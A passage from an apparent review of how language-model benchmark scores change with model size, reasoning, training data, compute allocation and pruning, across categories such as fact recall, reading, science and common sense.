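| Supplied text | BoolQ | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 63.2, 72.3, 78.8, 82.4 |
| Supplied text | FACTS Grounding | Gemma 3 tuned: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 36.4, 70.1, 75.8, 74.9 |
| Supplied text | RULER, 32,000 tokens | Gemma 4: 2.3, 4.5, 12, 31 | 83.0, 95.2, 96.4, 96.8 |
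| Supplied text | DROP | DeepSeek-V4 base: 284, 1,600 | 88.6, 88.7 |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 38.4, 56.2, 68.9, 70.6 |
| Science | GPQA | Qwen3 base: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 26.8, 28.3, 36.9, 44.4, 39.9, 49.5 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Gemma 3 tuned: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 19.2, 30.8, 40.9, 42.4 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Gemma 4 with reasoning: 2.3, 4.5, 12, 31 | 43.4, 58.6, 78.8, 84.3 |
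| Science | GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss, high reasoning: 21, 117 | 71.5, 80.1 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-V4, maximum reasoning: 284, 1,600 | 88.1, 90.1 |
| Common sense | WinoGrande | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 58.2, 64.7, 74.3, 78.8 |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 62.3, 77.2, 84.2, 85.6 |
| Common sense | PIQA | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 73.8, 79.6, 81.8, 83.3 |
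| Common sense | Social IQa | Gemma 3 base: 1, 4, 12, 27 | 48.9, 51.9, 53.4, 54.9 |
| Common sense | WinoGrande | Qwen3 base, 4-bit: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 | 57.9, 62.9, 68.2, 72.5 |
| Common sense | WinoGrande | DeepSeek-V4 base: 284, 1,600 | 79.5, 81.5 |

Scores can be compared within a row but often not between rows, because prompts and scoring differ. The table leaves out the mixture-of-experts members of the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families.

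**Fact recall** improves at every step in the table, but as models grow, the gains shrink on easy questions and increase on hard ones. Gemma 3 gains 43 points on TriviaQA per tenfold increase in size between 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 21 between 12 and 27 billion. Over the same ranges, its gain on SimpleQA rises from 3 points to more than 10. At 27 billion parameters, the model already answers most TriviaQA questions correctly but only one in ten SimpleQA questions.

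The choice of test affects the measured gain even more among the largest models. DeepSeek-V4 Pro beat Flash by 25.1 points on SimpleQA-Verified and by 28.7 on FACTS Parametric, another test of stored knowledge, but by only 2.8 on TriviaQA. Someone who looked only at TriviaQA would conclude that recall had nearly stopped improving. DeepSeek's researchers had expected a large gap on knowledge questions, since more parameters let a model retain more from training.

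The gpt-oss pair suggests that total parameters matter more here than active ones. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and it answers 2.5 times as many SimpleQA questions correctly. That fits Li's 2026 finding that recall follows the total count. Li also found no detectable improvement over time in recall at a given size, but a comparison of two DeepSeek models fits that result less well. V4 Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as DeepSeek's previous base model, V3.2, which has 671 billion, yet it matched or beat V3.2 on SimpleQA-Verified (30.1 against 28.3) and FACTS Parametric (33.9 against 27.1). One pair of models does not overturn a trend across 100, but it shows that better design or training can sometimes make up for a smaller size on factual questions too.

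**Answering from a supplied text** improves much more among small models than among large ones. FACTS Grounding scores nearly double between Gemma 3's 1B and 4B models, then rise 5.7 points and fall 0.9 over the next two sizes. On RULER, Gemma 4 already scores 95.2 with 4.5 billion parameters, and scores level off because the test is easy. When Google DeepMind lengthened the RULER texts to 128,000 tokens, the four Gemma 4 models scored 70.4, 86.6, 91.2 and 96.4. On GraphWalks, which asks models to trace connections through a network described in the prompt, they scored 4.1, 50.9, 71.0 and 82.3.

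The highest DROP scores may also be near the benchmark's practical limit. DeepSeek's V3.2, V4 Flash and V4 Pro all score between 88.2 and 88.7, although the largest is 5.6 times the size of the smallest.

The one substantial decline in this category is among Gemma 3 base models, where RULER scores fell from 90.6 at 12 billion parameters to 85.9 at 27 billion with texts of 32,000 tokens, and from 80.7 to 72.9 with texts of 128,000. After tuning, the larger model scored higher at both lengths, by 10.8 and 8.9 points, so the decline is unlikely to be a lasting effect of size.

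**Science** results differ by test. Gemma 3's score on ARC-Challenge levels off at about 70, well below the maximum. Gemma 2, the previous generation, levelled off at almost the same point, scoring 69.1 at 9 billion parameters and 71.4 at 27 billion. Google DeepMind scored this test by the likelihood of each option, adjusted for its length, which can produce much lower scores than other formats.

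*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests that the plateau is not a general limit on how well models answer school science questions. In that study, the 4.5-billion-parameter Gemma 4 answered 90.6% of 500 ARC-Challenge questions correctly, and the family's mixture-of-experts model, with 26 billion total parameters, answered 92.2%. Part of the improvement over Gemma 3 comes from the newer training. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller Gemma 4 model scored higher than the larger one, 87.8% to 85.8%, though the difference is within sampling error.

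The clearest fall in the table is on GPQA, where the score drops from 44.4% for Qwen3's 8B base model to 39.9% for the 14B one. These percentages match 88 and 79 correct answers out of 198, a difference of nine questions. On SuperGPQA, a much larger graduate-level test, Qwen Team reported higher scores with each increase in size, including a rise from 31.6% to 34.3% between the same two models. The GPQA drop is therefore weak evidence that science knowledge declined.

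Scores on GPQA Diamond, by contrast, are close to the maximum. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 89.9 for V4 Flash and 92.4 for V4 Pro, with the closed models Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 93.4 and 94.1. Scores still differ by model size on harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, Gemma 4's score rises from 5.2 at 12 billion parameters to 19.5 at 31 billion.

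**Common sense** is the least uniform category. WinoGrande scores rise throughout the table, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores rise more slowly above 80. The Social IQa score rises only 6.0 points as Gemma 3 grows 27-fold, and it ends at 54.9, far from any ceiling. Gopher's results on this test improved faster with worked examples, and Google DeepMind gave Gemma 3 none, so the format may again explain part of the slow progress.

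WinoGrande scores rise steadily with model size in both Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Like UnifiedQA's Quoref scores, they are evidence against a general decline in performance on entity questions as models get larger.

### Extended reasoning at a fixed size

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this off. Testers can then compare a model with itself, with the same parameters in both cases. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for both sizes with no reasoning and with maximum reasoning:

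| Model | GPQA Diamond, no reasoning | GPQA Diamond, maximum | SimpleQA-Verified, no reasoning | SimpleQA-Verified, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 284 billion | 71.2 | 88.1 | 23.1 | 34.1 |
| Pro, 1.6 trillion | 72.9 | 90.1 | 45.0 | 57.9 |

Pro, the larger model, led Flash by about 2 points in science and by 22 to 24 in fact recall. Reasoning helped more in science, where it added about 17 points at either size, than in recall, where it added 11 to 13. As a result, Flash with reasoning beat Pro without it by 15 points in science but trailed it by 11 in recall.

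Whether reasoning helped Flash more on science or on recall depends on the measure. Reasoning removed 59% of Flash's errors on GPQA Diamond, which tests science, but only 14% on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests recall. Relative to the starting scores, however, recall rose by almost half and science by about a quarter.

The gpt-oss models show a similar trade-off in science. They always reason, but users can set the level to low, medium or high. Going from low to high raised the smaller model's score on GPQA Diamond from 56.8 to 71.5 and the larger one's from 67.1 to 80.1, so the smaller model at the high level beat the larger one at the low level. OpenAI found that accuracy on most tasks rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reasoning's length, so each further gain requires many more tokens.

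Reasoning can help a model answer a question even when the answer is a single stored fact, such as a date of birth. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations for this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Extra computation therefore helps even when the text is meaningless, though the benefit on SimpleQA-Verified declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

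In another experiment, the researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was correct. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right answer easier to reach, but reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning helped mainly by improving recall rather than by breaking problems into steps.

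Reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimated separately whether a model had a fact encoded in its parameters and whether it could recall that fact directly. In models optimized for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5–15% of facts that were not encoded. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones.

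This would explain why reasoning added more points for larger Qwen3 models in *KoSimpleQA*. It added nothing at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.8 points at 1.7 billion, 1.7 at 4 billion and 2.5 at 8 billion. At the three larger sizes, the gain was about half of the model's score without reasoning. A model with few stored facts has few to recover, so reasoning widens the gap in points between small and large models here. Reasoning does not always help, since the 32-billion-parameter Korean model EXAONE 4.0 scored 1.1 points lower with it. Gekhman and colleagues found larger relative gains in weaker models, but they compared models from different developers and gave most weight to results over many attempts.

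Reasoning can also change how scores scale with model size. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test that combines separate statements of academic knowledge into questions, includes Qwen3 scores with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, scores were flat between 4 billion parameters (18.2) and 14 billion (18.0), then jumped to 27.8 at 32 billion. With reasoning, the same three models' scores rose steadily with size, from 23.6 to 30.8 to 37.3.

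### What else changes between sizes

Models in the same family share a training recipe but may not be trained on the same amount of text. Gemma 3's 1B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the largest model used about 189 times as much training compute as the smallest but has only 27 times as many parameters. Part of the rise along each Gemma 3 row therefore comes from extra text. Training text triples between 4B and 12B but grows by only a sixth between 12B and 27B, which could partly explain the slower gains between the two largest models.

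The gpt-oss pair has a similar problem. OpenAI used almost ten times as many chip-hours to train the larger model, though it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. The model card does not give exact token counts, so the effect of model size is hard to separate from that of the amount of training data.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. A small model trained this way with a strong teacher may score higher than its size alone would allow, which would make the curve of score against size look flatter. Google DeepMind trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation. Qwen Team used it in the later training of its smaller models and found that it gave better results than the full four-stage process, in about a tenth of the computing time.

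Later training can outweigh size. On *Encyclo-K*, a revised 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained specifically for reasoning scored 33.5. The original 4B scored 23.6 with reasoning switched on, and the original 14B scored 30.8. A chart that mixed the two releases would show performance falling from 4 to 14 billion parameters.

Developers also choose which tests to publish, and they tend to drop those that no longer distinguish their models or suit their aims. Gemma 3's report included seven tests of fact recall and common sense that are absent from Gemma 4's, so comparing the two generations in those categories requires running the tests again. Scores for closed models cannot show how performance changes with size, because their developers do not disclose sizes. Isolating the effect of size requires training models with different numbers of parameters on the same text.

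## Training experiments in which model size is varied on purpose

In *Neurograf v1*, Rotaru (2026) trained five Romanian language models with 160 million, 560 million, 1.5 billion, 3.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. All five used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and were trained on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. Rotaru then tested them on 1,000 four-choice questions from the Romanian edition of the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, each labelled with one of twelve topics.

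| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Loss on unseen text (bits per byte) | Grammar margin | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 791 | 0.8867 | 1.470 | 35.9% |
| 560 million | 224 | 0.7427 | 1.610 | 42.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 86 | 0.6657 | 1.709 | 51.6% |
| 3.2 billion | 41 | 0.6195 | 1.771 | 61.4% |
| 6 billion | 22 | 0.5876 | 1.779 | 65.0% |

The quiz used cloze scoring, averaged per token. The grammar margin comes from a separate test of 100 sentence beginnings, each with a correct and an incorrect ending. It is the average difference between the two endings' log-probabilities per token.

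A straight line fitted to the five quiz scores rises by 19.55 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with an R² of 0.975. Between neighboring sizes, from smallest to largest, the rates are about 12, 22, 30 and 13 points per tenfold increase, but these are uncertain because each score has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The linear trend can't continue past about 380 billion parameters, where the line would reach 100%.

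The loss follows its curve much more closely. With N in billions of parameters, Rotaru's fit is

loss = 0.4366 + 0.2602 × N^(−0.3047)

and none of the five models is more than 0.0006 away from it. A formula with three adjustable numbers will usually fit five points well, so the closeness of the fit proves less than it seems to.

How steeply the quiz scores rise with model size also depends on which parameters are counted. Each model has two tables, one for reading tokens and one for predicting them, and each table has an entry for all 80,000 tokens in the vocabulary. These tables hold about three quarters of the smallest model's parameters and a tenth of the largest model's. Excluding them from the count makes the largest model 125 times the size of the smallest instead of 36 times, and the same quiz scores then rise by only about 14.5 points per tenfold increase in size.

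### Twelve topics

All twelve topics had a positive slope, so no single subject produced the overall rise. History had the steepest slope, at 25.67 points per tenfold increase in model size, and science and technology had the shallowest, at 13.08. Medicine, gastronomy, and art and culture also had relatively shallow slopes.

| Topic | Points gained per tenfold increase | Accuracy of the 6-billion model |
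|---|---|---|
| History | 25.67 | 76.6% |
| Geography | 22.30 | 70.6% |
| Sport | 21.65 | 68.0% |
| Religion | 20.23 | 80.5% |
| Science and technology | 13.08 | 55.1% |

Some topics also improved more regularly than others. General knowledge scores stayed close to the line (R² = 0.991), while science and technology scores strayed well away from it (R² = 0.643). Science was one of the groups that improved steadily in the 2022 result, but the category probably covers different material in a television quiz.

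The experiment is strong evidence that every topic improves with model size, but weak evidence that topics improve at different rates. The steepest and shallowest measured slopes differed by 12.6 points. A thousand questions divided among twelve topics gives an average of 83 each. If every topic had 83 questions and the same true slope, sampling error alone would typically produce a difference of 10 to 14 points. The lower figure assumes that the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, and the higher one assumes no correlation.

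Topic sizes vary a lot, and Rotaru names medicine and religion as small ones. If history and science, the two topics at the extremes, have more than 83 questions each, the gap between them is less likely to be due to chance than this estimate suggests.

### Grammar levels off early

The grammar margin rose by 0.24 from the smallest model to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.07 from there to the largest. The two largest models had almost the same margin. Even the smallest model scored correct endings well above incorrect ones early in training. The test uses simple contrasts, so the margin on harder grammar might level off at a larger model size.

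Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, found a similar difference in English with far less text. They trained models of 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 million to 100 million words, for ten passes. Scores on BLiMP, a grammar test built from pairs of sentences, rose with size and then mostly levelled off. Scores on COMPS, which tests whether a model assigns plausible properties to concepts, kept rising over much of the size range when the models were trained on at least 50 million words.

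Among models trained on the least text, some scores fell as model size increased, even though the larger models fitted their training text better. The larger models overfitted, learning details of that text that did not carry over to new sentences. A score that falls with size can therefore result from too little training text rather than from anything about the question category.

The same researchers also tried recursive models, which pass each token through the same block of parameters many times. This adds computation without adding parameters. A recursive model with 124 million parameters beat an ordinary one with 1.22 billion on BLiMP, which tests grammar, but did worse on COMPS, which tests knowledge about concepts. The extra computation apparently made up for the missing parameters only in grammar.

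### Answers that flip during training

Rotaru also saved copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, and compared its quiz answers from one checkpoint to the next. Tens of questions, and sometimes more than a hundred, switched between right and wrong, even when the total score hardly changed. For example, if 60 answers become right and 55 become wrong, the score on 1,000 questions rises by only half a percentage point.

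Such flips matter more within a single topic. At the same rate, about 10 answers would change in a topic of 83 questions. If seven became right and three wrong, the topic's score would rise by nearly 5 points between two checkpoints of the same model.

A tiny change in the scores can reverse the order of two close candidates, so a flip does not necessarily mean that the model has learned or forgotten a fact. Flips became rarer toward the end of training, when the training algorithm was making smaller changes to the parameters, as we would expect if many flips involved near ties.

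Rotaru trained each size only once. A second run from a different random starting point might answer different questions correctly, and the 3-point margins do not include this source of error. It could easily cause a small dip in one topic between two sizes, but the overall rise of 29 points is far too large to explain this way.

Longer training did not make up for small size. The 160-million-parameter model reached 34–38% fairly early and stayed in that range, even though training continued to 791 tokens per parameter.

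### The scoring rule can reverse a gap between categories

The quiz also labels each question as Romanian or global in cultural context. The published percentages imply that 279 questions are Romanian and 721 are global. When Rotaru divided each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, all five models did better on the Romanian questions.

Rotaru then repeated the test to compare the models with two from other developers. Those models have different tokenizers, so the same answer can have a different number of tokens in each. Rotaru therefore divided by the number of bytes in the answer, which is the same for every model. The three smallest Neurograf models now did worse on Romanian questions than on global ones.

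| Parameters | Romanian minus global, scored per token | Romanian minus global, scored per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | +1.4 points | −2.2 points |
| 560 million | +1.1 | −2.9 |
| 1.5 billion | +5.0 | −1.7 |
| 3.2 billion | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| 6 billion | +3.3 | +2.2 |

The second column seems to show a weakness that larger models overcome, while the first shows none. With this many questions, sampling error could plausibly explain any gap smaller than about 7 points, so neither column establishes a real difference between the two groups. The change of sign, however, comes from the scoring rule rather than sampling error, because the models, questions and token probabilities are the same in both columns.

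The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on global questions changed the most, rising from 50.2% to 56.9%, while its score on Romanian questions stayed at 55.2%. One possible reason is that a Romanian tokenizer cuts foreign names into more pieces, which would change how the two rules treat them, but Rotaru did not test this. The overall slope rose slightly, to about 21.5 points per tenfold increase in model size, and the gain between the two largest models shrank from 3.6 points to 1.7.

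Janeiro and colleagues found a similar effect with languages. Their one-billion-parameter model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy in English than in Spanish. When they accepted 13 phrasings of each option instead of one, the gap fell to 0.5 points. Much of the apparent difference between the languages came from how familiar the wording was to the model.

The comparison with outside models shows how strongly performance in a category depends on the training text. RoLlama2-7B, an English-centered model trained further on Romanian, scored 69.5% on the global questions, higher than any Neurograf model, but only 53.1% on the Romanian ones. The Neurograf model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on the Romanian questions, though it is less than a quarter of the size.

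### Parameters against text at a fixed budget

Rotaru kept the amount of text fixed, so the larger models took more compute to train. Developers often have a fixed amount of compute instead, and must decide how to divide it between model size and text. Since C ≈ 6ND, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations could train a model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one of 200 million on 5 billion. The compute-optimal size is the one that performs best for a given amount of compute. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text.

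Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested T5) asked in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) whether the best model size for a given compute budget depends on the skill. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They then measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answers in 19 datasets, nine about knowledge and ten about code.

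The knowledge datasets came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and the MMLU subjects that depend on knowing facts. SQuAD normally tests reading, but the researchers removed its passages, which made it a test of recall. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is harder to define.

For each dataset and budget, the researchers plotted loss against model size, fitted a parabola, and took its lowest point as the best size. They compared this with the best size for predicting general text, which they took from Meta's published formula for its Llama 3 models. A skill is capacity-hungry if its best size is larger than that, and data-hungry if it is smaller, which leaves compute for more training text.

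At a fixed compute budget, every knowledge dataset favored larger models, while every code dataset favored smaller models trained on more data. The researchers noticed this pattern in about half of the datasets and then confirmed it in the rest, which they had set aside. They left one code benchmark, SWE-bench, out of the averages because the best model size for it at the lowest budgets was outside the range they had trained.

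Performance in a category can fall as model size grows if the developer holds compute fixed, because each larger model is then trained on less text. Beyond a certain size, the loss of text outweighs the benefit of the extra parameters, and that size is smaller for code than for knowledge questions. Between those two sizes, a larger model would do better on knowledge questions and worse at code.

The training text had more documents rich in facts (58.4%) than documents containing code (19.9%). To test whether this imbalance explained the difference between the two skills, the researchers varied the proportions at the smallest budget, with factual documents ranging from 22% to 85% and code from 11% to more than 80%. They trained 16 models on each mix.

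The best model size for a skill grew as that skill made up more of the training text. But when the researchers compared the skills at equal shares, such as 40% facts in one mix and 40% code in another, the best size was still larger for knowledge than for code. It also grew faster for knowledge as the share increased. The researchers suggest that facts take up more parameters because they are harder to compress than code, which follows rules and repeats itself.

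The two skills had the same best model size when the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text, or 2.7 times as much when measured on the datasets set aside for checking. Replacing factual text with code always made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, so matching the best sizes did not produce the best model overall.

Developers normally choose a model's size by measuring loss on a validation set, a sample of text held back from training. Roberts and colleagues tried three validation sets: general web pages, educational web pages, and code. Each closely tracked either the knowledge scores or the code scores, and none balanced the two.

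With the standard training mix, the best model size at the smallest budget differed by more than 30% between validation sets, and with some other mixes it differed by almost 50%. At the three largest budgets the difference was smaller but still above 10%. A developer who chooses model size by loss on web pages will get a somewhat larger model than one who chooses by loss on code, and the larger model will be relatively better at factual questions.

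The experiment has important limits. The researchers varied the mix only at the smallest budget, because repeating the test at every budget would have meant training well over 1,000 models. They also measured the probability of correct answers rather than how many questions the models got right. And code may not represent other kinds of reasoning, such as common sense or interpreting a passage.

A second study supports the finding about code with larger training runs. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code and used the results to predict the best ratio of tokens to parameters at a higher budget. They then trained three more models to check the prediction:

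| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss on unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The middle model did best, as predicted, although it was about a third the size of the largest. The losses differed by only 1–2%.

When Luo and colleagues held the amount of text fixed, loss on code fell with every increase in model size, and by more than loss on ordinary language did. Code is also "data-hungry", meaning that extra text helps so much that, at a fixed budget, a smaller model trained on more text does better than a larger one trained on less. But a model family trained on a fixed amount of text, like Neurograf, would probably improve steadily on code as size increases.

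### Do gaps between subjects close?

If categories improve at different rates, the gaps between them must change as models grow. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured these changes directly in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. They found the best balance of model size and amount of training text at each budget, so their results describe growth in compute, not in parameters alone.

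Their method compares the loss in one group of questions with the loss in a reference group:

G(C) = loss in the group / loss in the reference group = γ × C^Δβ

Here γ sets the size of the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two groups' rates of improvement. If the group starts behind, a negative Δβ means it is catching up and a positive Δβ means it is falling further behind.

The researchers applied this to MMLU, with science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the reference group. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, a mixture of web pages and machine-written rephrasings, the STEM loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 and the humanities loss from 3.16 to 1.61 as compute grew a hundredfold. The ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss therefore dropped from 1.29 to 1.03, which corresponds to a Δβ of about −0.05.

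The gaps also narrowed with the other two collections. With Common Pile, which contains many academic and legal documents, the humanities, social sciences and miscellaneous subjects all ended within 5% of STEM. With DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages, the humanities still trailed STEM by 12%, down from 21%. Held and colleagues conclude that the subjects converge as compute grows.

The humanities and STEM may not stay level, however, because nothing in the formula makes the ratio stop at 1. If the Nemotron trend continued, the humanities would overtake STEM at about twice the largest budget tested, and a new gap would open in the other direction.

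Two subjects can converge in loss while their accuracies move apart, so these results don't necessarily contradict Rotaru's, where history pulled away from science. The fitted slopes suggest that both of Rotaru's topics started somewhere in the 30s, and they ended 21.5 points apart. In a four-choice quiz, all topics start near 25% when models are very small, so any difference in their rates of improvement makes the scores spread out. Loss has no such common starting point, and its initial gaps partly reflect how predictable the wording of the answers is.

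Held and colleagues also found that the question format affects how smooth the curves look. With lettered options, the fit between compute and MMLU loss had an R² of only 0.28, though accuracy reached 82.0%. With cloze scoring, the R² was 0.68, but accuracy reached only 57.7%. As a compromise, they showed the model all the options and then scored the full text of each, including its letter. This gave an R² of 0.61 and a top accuracy of 81.3%. An irregular curve for a subject may therefore reflect the question format more than the models' knowledge.

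The researchers also measured how well the models predicted written English from different countries. The gap with US English narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore, and widened for Sri Lanka and Nigeria, although predictions improved for all four. Predictions improved faster for varieties with more speakers online.

Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately for these varieties. Increasing only the size changed the gaps much as increasing compute had. All the varieties improved together when only the amount of text increased, so the gaps barely changed. If the same holds for question categories, which they did not test, adding parameters would do more than adding text to change which categories a model is relatively good at.

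### Shrinking a trained model

Researchers can also vary size by removing parameters from a trained model. This is called pruning, and it usually means setting the least useful weights to zero. An advantage is that the original and pruned models were trained on the same text.

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared how pruning affects a model's recall of facts and its use of information in the prompt. Their main tests covered four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They measured how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

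| Task | Share of weights removed with little loss |
|---|---|
| Answer from memory (TriviaQA, WebQuestions) | 30%, 40% |
| Answer with a supporting passage (part of TriviaQA, Natural Questions) | 50%, 60% |
| Give the made-up answer stated in a passage instead of the true one | 70% |
| Work out a numerical rule from examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The third task is the most informative because a model cannot succeed at it by remembering the fact. Some models even did better on it after pruning. This may be because a model with weaker memory is more likely to follow the passage, though the researchers did not establish this.

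Jin and colleagues found the same difference between models that had been small from the start. Meta trained all its OPT models on the same number of tokens, so comparing them tests the effect of size alone. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion reduced accuracy on questions answered from memory by more than 5%. When a passage was supplied, the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the 30-billion-parameter model's. This matches the published scores of recent families, in which fact recall keeps rising with size while accuracy on questions answered from a supplied text levels off. Jin and colleagues suggest that each independent fact needs its own share of the parameters, whereas one general mechanism can handle many kinds of information in the prompt.

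Later work mostly confirms that recall is fragile. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes LLM-KICK, a set of tests in which all pruning methods significantly damaged performance on knowledge-heavy tasks after removing only 25–30% of the weights. Models pruned in a fixed, regular pattern lost more than 97% of their accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions. The models still seemed to predict text reasonably well in general, so an overall measure would have missed the damage.

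*UniComp* (2026) found an apparently opposite pattern. In compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scores on knowledge tests stayed fairly stable while scores on mathematics and graduate-level science fell sharply. But the knowledge tests (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag) were all multiple choice, whereas Jin and colleagues had required the models to write the answer.

That difference in format may explain much of the conflict. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested pruned models on the same kind of knowledge in both formats, with questions in several languages. Many of the models could still pick the right answer from a list but no longer gave it when they had to write the answer themselves. The first token of the correct answer had typically dropped from most probable to third or fourth. Sampling several answers, or adding one worked example to the prompt, often recovered the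 correct answer.

Some of the facts that pruning seems to erase may therefore still be in the model but harder to retrieve. This cannot fully explain Jin and colleagues' result, since their prompts already included a worked example. It also doesn't explain why *UniComp* found large losses on GPQA, which is also multiple choice.

How a model is compressed also affects which skills suffer. One common method replaces each large table of weights with a product of smaller ones, keeping the directions in which the model's internal signals vary most. *Beyond Variance* (2026) argues that this discards factual knowledge, and proposes a version that protects it. At the same compressed size, the new version scored 50.4% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, against 42.8% for the standard one. The gain was smaller on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 41.2% to 45.5%.

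Pruning is therefore an imperfect substitute for training a smaller model, and its effects depend on the model's original size. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognize the right answer at all after pruning, so a different prompt or a wider search was less likely to recover it.

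## Analyses of single questions: rare facts and question difficulty

Training and pruning experiments suggest that storing facts takes up parameters. But one fact may appear thousands of times in the training data and another only once, and a category such as history contains both kinds. Some researchers have therefore grouped questions by fact rarity or question difficulty, and found that accuracy changes differently with model size in different groups.

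### Counting the documents behind a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model answers a question better when more of its training documents contain the answer. The researchers counted those documents using entity linking, which finds names in a text and matches each one to a database entry. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the entities are Dante Alighieri and the answer, Florence, and every training document that mentions both counts as relevant.

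The count of documents that mention both entities is only approximate. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention both entities still predicted accuracy better than counting documents that mention one. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either entity alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

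Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM is a family of multilingual models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Its largest model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy also increased with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

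To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers also looked at human answers to Natural Questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. But the human annotators had the source text in front of them, so their results show only that these questions were not harder to understand.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the relevant documents themselves improve accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a new model on the remaining data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, most of which the first model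 had already got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of C4 and made the second model slightly worse overall, but that would not explain why accuracy fell more on questions with more deleted documents.

On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.98). By extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task. That is about 600,000 times the size of the largest open models of 2026. The estimate is fragile because the BLOOM models span only about 2.5 orders of magnitude in size, and the extrapolation covers nearly seven more. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ parameters as an example of the size needed, which is a thousand times smaller.

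### Popular and obscure entities

Few developers release their training text, so document counts are often unavailable. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views instead. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying popularity. Each question asks about one of 16 relationships, such as a film's director or a place's country.

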